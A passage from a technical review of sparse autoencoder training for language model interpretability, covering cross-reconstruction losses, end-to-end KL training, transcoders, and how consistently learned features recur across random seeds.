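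These results conflict with the advice of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that most public autoencoders have too low an L0. Both can be right, because a low L0 can mix features while a high k makes the selection unstable. But the trend with k may also be partly an artefact. A higher k makes latents more active in general, so different latents fall into the 0.5% to 5% range. The sensitivity score also counts a failure when a latent for a particular word switches off because the paraphrase drops that word.

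### Reconstructing one view from another

Cross-reconstruction needs no penalty on codes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, take two neighbouring passages of 32 to 512 tokens from one document and average the activation vectors in each. Their Cross-Chunk autoencoder encodes the average of one passage, μ_A, and tries to reconstruct the average of the other, μ_B:

½ ( ‖μ_B − x̂(μ_A)‖² + ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_B)‖² )

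The language model processes the passages separately, so μ_A cannot contain anything computed from the other passage. This separation is stricter than in Temporal autoencoders, where the model has already processed the earlier token when it processes the later one. A constant code could predict only the average passage, so collapse would increase the loss here too.

Two comparisons help separate the effects. Mean-Chunk also works on averages but reconstructs its own input, which isolates the effect of averaging. Joint-Chunk reconstructs its own input with all 65,536 latents and the neighbour with only the first half. Wang and colleagues trained all of these, along with BatchTopK and Temporal autoencoders, on Qwen3.5-9B activations using the same one billion tokens.

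Averaging alone explains much of the benefit. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% of those from Mean-Chunk represented a concept that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% of those from BatchTopK. Mean-Chunk also detected 66% of the places where a model abandoned one line of reasoning for another, even after cue words such as "wait" were removed, while BatchTopK and Temporal autoencoders detected under 5%.

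Cross-Chunk was best at finding the other passage from the same document when the two shared few words, a task that closely resembles its training objective. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal autoencoder, the best of the token-level methods. Cross-Chunk's codes cannot replace the original activation vectors, because they were not trained to preserve the details of their own passage.

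*SPARC* applies cross-reconstruction to different models. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, process each image with two vision models, DINO and CLIP, and its caption with CLIP's text encoder. Each of these three streams has its own encoder and decoder, but all share a list of 8,192 latents. If xˢ is the activation vector in stream s, zˢ its code and Dₛ the decoder, the loss is

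Σₛ ‖xˢ − Dₛ(zˢ)‖² + λ Σ ‖xᵗ − Dₜ(zˢ)‖²

where the second sum covers every pair of different streams s and t, and each error is relative to the variance in its stream. *SPARC* also makes a hard choice that the loss doesn't contain. Before selecting the top 64 latents, it adds up their values across the three streams, so the same latents are available to all three. The experiments tested the two parts separately. Agreement here is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the labels of the images that most activate a latent in two different streams.

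| Selection of latents | Cross-reconstruction | Agreement | Dead latents, by stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 0.80 | 15.6% |
| Shared | No | 0.73 | 1.6% to 1.8% |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 | 2.4% to 45.0% |
| Separate | No | 0.17 | 0% to 14.1% |

Most of the agreement comes from the shared selection. Some of it is automatic, since a latent can be active only on images where the combined streams select it. Cross-reconstruction adds 0.07 to the agreement score but raises the share of dead latents about ninefold. With cross-reconstruction, sharing the selection lowered CLIP's own explained variance from 0.73 to 0.66 for images and from 0.87 to 0.73 for captions. DINO's rose from 0.07 to 0.69, because its decoder had failed almost completely with separate selection.

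Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also trained a version with ten encoders, including three that turn text into vectors, and cross-reconstruction remained stable. The same loss could be used to compare two language models, or two layers of one model, on the same text. These experiments don't show whether the loss would work on the internal activations of a model that generates text. The number of decoder passes grows with the square of the number of streams.

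### Invariant atoms

An agreement term specifies which differences the latents should ignore, but not which ones they should keep. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) specifies both. It starts from 1,400 sentences, each with about 24 paraphrases and 21 versions with a changed meaning, all written by a language model. For a question about battery storage, one paraphrase is a casual rewording, and one changed version is about capacitors instead.

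Their method represents differences between activation vectors, taken at the last token. Let Δₘ be the difference that a change of meaning causes and Δₚ the difference that a paraphrase causes. The method learns a dictionary A of 256 directions, called atoms, and a code α with 32 active entries, by minimising

‖Δₘ − Aα‖² + λ‖AᵀΔₚ‖²

plus a penalty on overlap between atoms. The second part is small when paraphrasing moves the activation vector at right angles to the atoms. An empty dictionary would make it zero, but could not reconstruct any change of meaning.

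Ahtesham and Zhong test the atoms by dividing the atoms' squared response to changes of meaning by their squared response to paraphrases. Across seven language models, random directions scored 0.57 to 0.86, so paraphrasing moved the activation vectors further than changing the meaning did. This is a reason to be cautious about judging similarity of meaning by distance. Atoms trained on the reconstruction part of the loss alone scored 0.58 to 1.02, and those trained on the full loss scored 1.05 to 2.05. The full loss raised the relative reconstruction error by only 0.01 to 0.04. The ratio also stayed above 1 for kinds of paraphrase absent from training, and for new sentences in six of the seven models.

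The atoms affect the models' predictions. Subtracting the active atoms' contribution from the activation vector of a sentence with a changed meaning closed 7% to 29% of the gap between the model's predictions for that sentence and for the original. Subtracting other atoms of matching size had almost no effect. The atoms describe the change from one sentence to another rather than a single activation vector, so the loss would need adapting before it could train an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

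### The gap on translations and noise

Translations are an obvious choice of view for training latents that work across languages, but there seems to be no published sparse autoencoder trained to give matching latents for them. The closest work is *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), which trains the language model itself for agreement between English and Arabic texts by adding a contrastive or squared loss to pretraining.

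That experiment also faced a problem that an autoencoder would share, because the words of a translation don't line up one to one with the original. It had translations only of whole documents, so it cut both versions into the same number of chunks and assumed that chunks in the same position had similar content. The other methods avoid the problem by comparing neighbouring tokens, averages over passages, or the last token of a sentence.

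A loss term that rewards agreement between translations would also have to improve on a strong baseline, because the "Byzantine Empire" latent that Peng and colleagues describe already activates on English, French and Spanish phrases. For agreement between noisy views, the nearest example is the diffusion autoencoders described above, but their loss has no agreement term.

### What each choice of view discards

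Whatever differs between the views becomes weaker or disappears from the latents under the constraint.

| Views | What tends to weaken | Evidence from sparse autoencoders on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring tokens | The identity and grammar of individual words | Several models, mostly small |
| Neighbouring passages | Names, numbers and wording found in only one passage | One model |
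| Paraphrases | Style, tone and choice of words | Agreement term tested on GPT-2 |
| Translations | Which language and script a text uses | None known |
| Two models | Whatever only one of them represents | None on generative models |

The method is meant to cause some of these losses, but they can go further than intended. Ahtesham and Zhong broke down their ratio by type of change on four of the language models. The ratio was 1.69 to 4.82 for negation but only 0.49 to 0.58 for replacing one thing with another, such as a battery with a capacitor, so the atoms responded less to these replacements than to paraphrases. Paraphrases also swap words, and the penalty seems to have suppressed the atoms' response to both kinds of swap. Such latents would be a poor choice for identifying which drug or person a text mentions.

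The definition of a paraphrase also matters. Ahtesham and Zhong count turning a statement into a question or a command as preserving its meaning, but they count a change of intent as altering it. A user who wants to detect requests would need a different definition.

The safest arrangement is to apply the constraint to only part of the dictionary. In Temporal autoencoders, the unconstrained low-level latents alone were enough to predict parts of speech, so they still carried grammatical detail. Joint-Chunk similarly leaves half its latents unconstrained. Before relying on such a division, it is worth using a few labelled examples to check that the unconstrained latents still distinguish the details the views leave out.

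## Training to preserve the language model's output

The objectives described so far compare activation vectors, codes or decoder directions, and none depends on what the language model computes from the activations. Suppose activation vectors have two independent entries, the first always 2 or −2 and the second always 1 or −1, and later layers use only the second. An autoencoder that can represent just one entry has a squared error of 1 if it keeps the first and 4 if it keeps the second. Ordinary training therefore keeps the first and discards the only entry that later layers use.

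### Equal errors, unequal damage

A March 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small replaced an activation vector with either an autoencoder's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. Autoencoder errors seemed unusually harmful, so reducing them further might not make the reconstructions more faithful.

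Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but found that random vectors were a poor comparison because real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. When they instead took steps along the difference between two other activation vectors, either real or simulated, the effect of a reconstruction was generally close to that of a step of equal size, though this depended on the layer. The errors are therefore about as harmful as ordinary differences between texts, which is still a problem because those differences include content that the model uses.

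Other tests also suggest that reconstructions are not especially strange inputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activation vectors step by step towards a target. On average, the output changed fastest at about step 41 for both real activation vectors and their reconstructions as targets, and at about step 52 for random targets. The reconstruction errors also have a regular structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the activation vector predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length.

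The size of a reconstruction error is a poor predictor of its effect on the model's output. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of a change in GPT-2's activations on its loss could vary by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on the direction of the change.

### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a paper from Apollo Research, train the autoencoder on the model's output instead. Each training step has four parts:

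1. The language model reads a text and gives its probabilities for each next token, p.
2. At one layer, the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the activation vectors.
3. The rest of the model runs on the reconstructions and gives new probabilities, q.
4. The loss compares q with p, and its gradient passes back through the later layers to the autoencoder. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The loss is

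KL(p‖q) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the KL divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large when q is very low for a token to which the original model gave a high probability. The second part is the usual L1 penalty.

The ordinary prediction loss would be a weaker target than the KL divergence because it depends only on the probability given to the token that comes next. Suppose the original model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first candidate is correct, the prediction loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4, or about 0.42.

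### Matching the later layers

Many different vectors can lead to the same output, partly because GPT-2 rescales an activation vector to a standard size before each component uses it. A vector that is much too short can therefore work almost as well as the original. This let end-to-end autoencoders shrink their reconstructions, which at layer 6 averaged only 31% of the original length (excluding the first token of each text), compared with 92% for ordinary autoencoders. Later layers add their own results to the vector, and these additions have a larger effect when the vector is short.

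The autoencoder could also learn a direction that triggers an operation in a later layer which the model normally uses for another purpose or never uses. The predictions would be right, but the latents would describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform. Braun and colleagues found signs of such differences when they trained autoencoders end to end. Activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with ordinary training, and two runs with different seeds learned quite different latents.

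Their remedy is to penalise those distances as well. If aₖ is the original activation vector at a later layer k and âₖ the one that results from the reconstruction, the loss becomes

KL(p‖q) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) + β Σₖ ‖aₖ − âₖ‖²

with β divided evenly among the later layers. This brought the errors in later layers close to those of ordinary autoencoders, and the latents became similar across seeds.

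The loss has no error term for the layer where the autoencoder sits, so the autoencoder can leave out content that makes no difference later. At layer 10, for example, Braun and colleagues found a group of 593 latents from the ordinary autoencoder that all pointed away from the direction in which activations vary most. The autoencoder trained with later-layer matching had only two latents in that group, and it reconstructed this direction badly except at the first token. The direction mattered little to the model's predictions. However, each layer passes most of its input on to the next, so the later-layer terms still reward reconstructing some content that the model never uses.

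### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders with 46,080 latents on about 410 million tokens. The table compares runs with similar increases in GPT-2's prediction loss, which is 3.139 without an autoencoder:

| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
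| 2 | With later-layer matching | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | With later-layer matching | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | With later-layer matching | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

Ordinary autoencoders needed about twice as many active latents per token for a similar loss. A larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap. The number of live latents is weaker evidence, because a higher learning rate also reduces it.

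Training to match later layers seemed to reduce feature splitting. The ordinary autoencoder at layer 6 had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the one trained to match later layers had latents for "by" in a broad range of contexts.

Automated interpretability scores, based on about 200 latents per autoencoder, showed no difference between ordinary training and later-layer matching at similar L0. At similar loss, later-layer matching scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The benefit may therefore come from needing fewer active latents rather than better latents at a given L0. When Olmo and colleagues asked three people to rate latents, those from autoencoders trained on KL alone did slightly worse.

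In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments on GPT-2, training to preserve the output did not make individual latents affect it more. They added the decoder directions of inactive latents to the model's activation vectors. Directions from end-to-end training had the least effect on the output, and those from later-layer matching had no more effect than those from ordinary training. The comparison may be unfair to end-to-end training, because it used autoencoders with similar L0, and end-to-end training explains more of the output at the same L0. Even so, a reconstruction can preserve the output even if its latents are not good for steering.

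### A short KL phase after ordinary training

End-to-end training is slow, and most of its benefit may not require it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains on reconstruction error for 475 million tokens and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million. The loss in this phase is

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

where α is the reconstruction error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch. The two parts are then equal, and the total is as large as the reconstruction error alone, so an existing sparsity penalty needs little or no retuning. (The gradient has to treat α as a constant. Otherwise α KL would simply equal the reconstruction error, and the KL divergence would have no influence.) A fixed weight would be hard to choose, because the two losses differed by a factor of anywhere from 50 to 1,000.

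The short phase closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with reconstructed activations. On Gemma-2-2B, with TopK autoencoders of about 65,000 latents, it matched or beat training on KL and reconstruction error throughout at k = 40, 80 and 160. It did worse at k = 20, where it had not finished converging. At k = 160, training on reconstruction error alone did about as well as training on both throughout, so the large advantage Braun and colleagues found over L1 autoencoders does not hold in every setting.

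KL training seems to correct a simple fault, since Karvonen got more than half of the improvement from a rank-2 update, a very restricted change to each of the autoencoder's weight matrices. Training on KL alone in this phase gave the same prediction loss as the combined loss but much worse reconstruction, so it is better to keep the reconstruction term.

Better predictions did not consistently improve the latents. After the KL phase, L1 autoencoders were better at changing one fact about an entity without changing others, but worse at spurious correlation removal. TopK autoencoders changed less, getting worse at the first test and better at the second.

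### Using gradients to select latents

Gradient SAEs, the method of Olmo and colleagues, keep reconstruction error as the loss but change which latents TopK selects. Let g be the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation vector. The product dᵢ·g estimates how much the loss changes when latent i adds one unit of its decoder direction. The method keeps the k latents with the highest scores on

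zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·g|)

with β = 100,000. Suppose two latents have values of 2 and 1, and dᵢ·g is 0.00001 for the first and 0.00004 for the second. Their scores are 4 and 5, so with k = 1 the method selects the second latent, although its value is smaller. Only selected latents receive a gradient, so the dictionary gradually shifts towards directions that affect the output.

At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, reconstruction was about as good as with TopK, and the model's loss rose slightly less. At k = 32, 34% of latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. The clearest gain was in steering, where adding a latent's direction raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards over five times as much as with TopK, and raised the probability of other tokens less. Human raters found the two kinds of latents about equally interpretable.

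The selection rule has an awkward consequence. The prediction loss depends on the token that actually comes next, so the code for one token depends on the following token, which the language model had not yet seen. Users also need a backward pass through the later layers each time they compute a code. The steering test covers individual tokens, and Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the gain extends to more abstract behaviour. (Attribution-guided distillation also scores latents by gradients, but does so to find latents that recur across training runs.)

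### Adapting the model around a fixed autoencoder

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the autoencoder fixed and trains the language model to work with the reconstructions. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little compute because it trains only a small correction added to each of the model's large weight matrices. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss in tests on models of up to 27 billion parameters.

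In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the short KL phase did slightly better than corrections throughout the model and much better than corrections only after the autoencoder. Corrections before the autoencoder are also a problem for L1 and JumpReLU, because they can improve the output by making more latents active. The main objection to corrections, which also applies to the model that Miller and colleagues fine-tuned, is that a finding about the latents may not hold for the original model.

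### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts the output of a model component from that component's input. The component is usually a feedforward layer, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. If x is the layer's input and y its output, the transcoder computes a sparse code from x, uses the code to produce ŷ, a reconstruction of y, and is trained with the loss ‖y − ŷ‖². Unlike an autoencoder trained on y, which describes only the layer's output, a transcoder also shows which properties of the input led to that output.

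Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a skip connection, a matrix that maps the input directly to the output:

ŷ = Dz + Sx + b

The matrix S models the linear part of the layer's behaviour, so the latents don't have to. Paulo and colleagues trained skip transcoders and ordinary autoencoders for the same MLP layers, using TopK with 32 active latents. The detection score is the percentage of texts for which another language model, given a description of a latent, correctly predicts whether the latent activates. Each cell gives the autoencoder's result, then the skip transcoder's.

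| Model | Detection score | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2 → 80.9 | 1.10% → 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7 → 83.8 | 0.49% → 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 → 79.4 | 1.50% → 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 → 79.6 | 1.60% → 0.53% |

Without the skip connection, a transcoder on Pythia-160M scored 78.7 for detection but increased the loss by 1.23%, more than the autoencoder did. On this model, most of the gain in interpretability therefore comes from the change of task, and the gain in fidelity comes from the skip connection. But no latent describes what passes through the skip connection, so part of the improvement in loss comes from an unexplained component. Transcoders also absorbed features about as often as autoencoders. The transcoder objective preserves one layer's computation, whether or not later layers depend on it.

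### The Goodhart objection

If an autoencoder is trained on reconstruction error, the increase in the language model's loss is a fairly independent check. Training to preserve the output makes this check the target, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that an explanation of a network should be preferred if it accounts for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

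The reply gives a good reason to want a faithful output, but a faithful output still isn't evidence of anything else. Training on KL divergence alone matched the output while later activations differed from the original model's. Training to match the later layers as well corrects this, but a match there is then also something the autoencoder was trained to produce.

End-to-end training does less well on tests outside its objective. Karvonen found that full training on KL and reconstruction error gave about the same prediction loss as the short KL phase, but notably worse scores for absorption, spurious correlation removal and two other tests. These runs had no later-layer matching. Karvonen suspects the cause is unshuffled data, since end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order. But the ordinary autoencoders in the comparison used the same unshuffled data, so this can't be the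 whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that the latents are more faithful to the model but harder to interpret.

Reconstructions can also score well on average while damaging a particular behaviour. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) trains reconstructions to keep whatever information a linear classifier could extract from the original activation vectors. The added loss fits one linear predictor to the originals and another to the reconstructions, using the same random targets, and penalises differences between their predictions. In three pairs of runs on GPT-2 small, the KL divergence on web text was 1% to 2.6% lower than with ordinary training. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task that requires the model to name the right person at the end of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Studying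 a specific behaviour therefore requires testing it with the reconstructions substituted for the original activations.

### Cost and scale

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| End-to-end, with or without later-layer matching | 2 to 3.5 times the runtime of ordinary training on GPT-2 small |
| Short KL phase | About half the time of full end-to-end training |
| Gradient-weighted TopK | No significant slowdown on GPT-2 models, but needs gradients after training too |
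| Low-rank adaptation of the model | Slightly more time than the short KL phase |
| Decoder-preserving loss | 21% more per training step, with stored activations |

End-to-end training takes more computation than ordinary training, and the ratio grows when a project needs several autoencoders. Ordinary training can run the language model once, stop at the chosen layer, and use the stored activations for every autoencoder. End-to-end training has to run the whole model, forwards and backwards, for each one. For six autoencoders at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that running the language model could take up to 48 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

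Transcoders avoid this extra computation because they can train on stored inputs and outputs, and they have reached the largest scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides skip transcoders and JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Replacing all of a model's MLP layers at once remains much harder than replacing one. According to Karvonen, early attempts with transcoders that span several layers matched the original model's output only about half the time, even for fairly simple behaviours.

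For someone who already has an autoencoder, the short KL phase is the easiest of these methods to try. The phase changes decoder directions, so existing descriptions of the latents may no longer be accurate, and the earlier version is worth keeping. A skip transcoder is better for tracing how a particular MLP layer produces its output, though users should check how much of that output goes through the skip connection.

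## Measuring whether features recur across seeds

Pure end-to-end training runs with different seeds learned quite different latents, which was one sign that the training had gone wrong. However, the measured difference between two runs depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and matched 66.6% of latents by one criterion and 2.2% by a stricter one.

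### Matching two dictionaries

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train two or more autoencoders on the same activation vectors with the same settings, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.
2. Compute the cosine between every decoder direction in one run and every decoder direction in the other.
3. Pair up the latents. This is necessary because latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other.
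4. Count a pair as shared if its cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, and report the share of latents that pass.

There are two common ways to do the pairing. Best match gives each latent the most similar latent in the other run, even if another latent has already taken it. One-to-one matching uses each latent once and makes the total cosine as large as possible. Papers often call it Hungarian matching, after the algorithm that finds the solution. Suppose run A and run B have three latents each, with these cosines:

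| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The best matches for run A's three latents have cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, so two latents count as shared. B1 is the best match for both A1 and A2, but one-to-one matching can pair it with only one of them. The highest total comes from pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. These pairs have cosines of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30, so only one latent counts as shared. Taking the best match for each latent in run B also gives one shared latent, because nothing in run A resembles B2 or B3.

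The two methods give different results here because A1 and A2 are similar. A1 is 18 degrees from B1 and A2 is 26 degrees from B1, so A1 and A2 are at most 44 degrees apart. Such cases seem uncommon in trained autoencoders. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both methods on GPT-2 and got almost the same set of matched latents.

The threshold matters more. A cosine of 0.7 almost never occurs by chance. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for another random direction would have a cosine of about 0.14. But 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched latents can still differ substantially. In the earlier absorption example, the absorbing direction (p + c)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with both p and c, so a latent that has absorbed its parent in one run would count as a match for a clean latent in another.

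### Averages, probabilities and codes

Some measures avoid the threshold. The mean best-match cosine averages each latent's highest cosine, which gives 0.72 for run A in the example. The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, averages the absolute cosines after one-to-one matching. For two dictionaries with m latents each, it is

(1/m) × the largest possible sum of |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over one-to-one pairings

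In the example this is (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.52.

These measures all describe a whole dictionary, whereas the reappearance probability is for a single latent. It is the share of other runs that contain a match for that latent. A latent with a match in 57 of 95 other runs has an estimated probability of 0.6.

To compare the codes, which none of these measures uses, one matches the latents of the two autoencoders, runs both on the same token, and divides the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). If one autoencoder activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and the other activates the partners of 2, 3 and 4, the IoU is 2/4.

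### Why 30% and 0.80 can both be right

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions of different runs separately. They used a strict rule, counting a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, two runs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, a figure later papers often quote. Two runs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

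Latents without a counterpart had worse descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and activated on characters inside longer, often non-English words. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds.

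Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Their TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This is compatible with the 30% pass rate, because PW-MCC is an average similarity. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80 and passes, or that a little over a third of the pairs are nearly identical and the rest fall just short of the 0.7 threshold. Requiring the encoder directions to agree as well can only lower the pass rate.

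Song and colleagues also used smaller autoencoders, with 16,384 latents, an eighth of the number on Llama, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve on a small model rather than an estimate for a typical public autoencoder.

In the Gemma comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the measures gave very different results for the same pair of dictionaries. The mean cosine after matching was 0.454. The encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The lenient criterion, which requires only a shared partner, accepts some poor matches. In another pair of autoencoders, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, it paired a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical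 expressions and code.

(That study varies the amount of training data, not the seed. Two of the three example pairs it prints have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights.)

### Which latents recur

In the most detailed study so far, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They paired each latent with its best match by decoder direction alone, which is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's rule. On average, a latent reappeared in another run with probability about 0.75. Roughly 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

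Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, with typical descriptions such as "words starting with 'Div'" and "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". Stable latents respond to things like reflexive pronouns or negations such as "no longer". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone, without being told what the groups were.

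Unstable latents are also rarer. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Song and colleagues found the same tendency on Pythia-160M:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

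Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by setting groups of latents to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and a latent for a rare string barely affects the average loss even if it matters a lot whenever that string appears. Someone looking for a rare behaviour therefore can't assume that unstable latents are negligible.

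### Different directions in the same subspace

The decoder directions of unstable latents change from seed to seed but stay in much the same subspace, so these latents are not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that captured most of the variation in these directions in one run, and it fitted the unstable latents of other runs almost as well.

A small synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. It used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Across seeds, the 80 features outside the plane reappeared almost every time. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, because many sets of directions can cover a plane.

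The experiment shows that a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability, but it is less clear whether this is the main cause in GPT-2. The unstable directions there had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they are spread across) of 59% to 65% of the space's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable directions. That is still more than 450 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane. There were also about five times as many stable directions, and a larger set tends to have a higher effective rank.

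A control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 gives a better reason to care about stability. Autoencoders trained on its activations had very few stable latents, but automated descriptions of their latents could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the language model has learned, and measuring it can reveal a failure that the automated interpretability score misses.

### Sparsity and training data

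Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of autoencoder on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

L1 is the most stable and reconstructs worst. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where the L1 dictionary contained many rarely active latents that lowered its average stability. They compared each method at its own best settings rather than at equal L0, so the other two studies are better evidence of how L1 itself affects stability.

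The decline becomes steep at larger k. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M using three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Much of the dictionary was dead at k = 256, but even among live latents only about 16% were stable. This k is half the number of dimensions, and TopK tends to learn dense latents in that range.

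Longer training makes latents more likely to recur across seeds. Lim and colleagues found that 15% of latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion, excluding those that matched in only one of the other two runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

Good reconstruction arrives much earlier than stable latents. For the BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared short runs with one trained on 500 million tokens:

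| Tokens in the short run | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Both cosines above 0.7 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction and several benchmark scores were already close to those of the long run. An autoencoder can therefore seem fully trained by the usual metrics while most of its latents are still changing.

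Published recurrence rates may also overstate the agreement that someone would find by repeating an experiment from scratch. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every seed on the same data in the same order, which probably makes the runs easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between them don't show that independent runs would agree.

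### Predicting stability from one run

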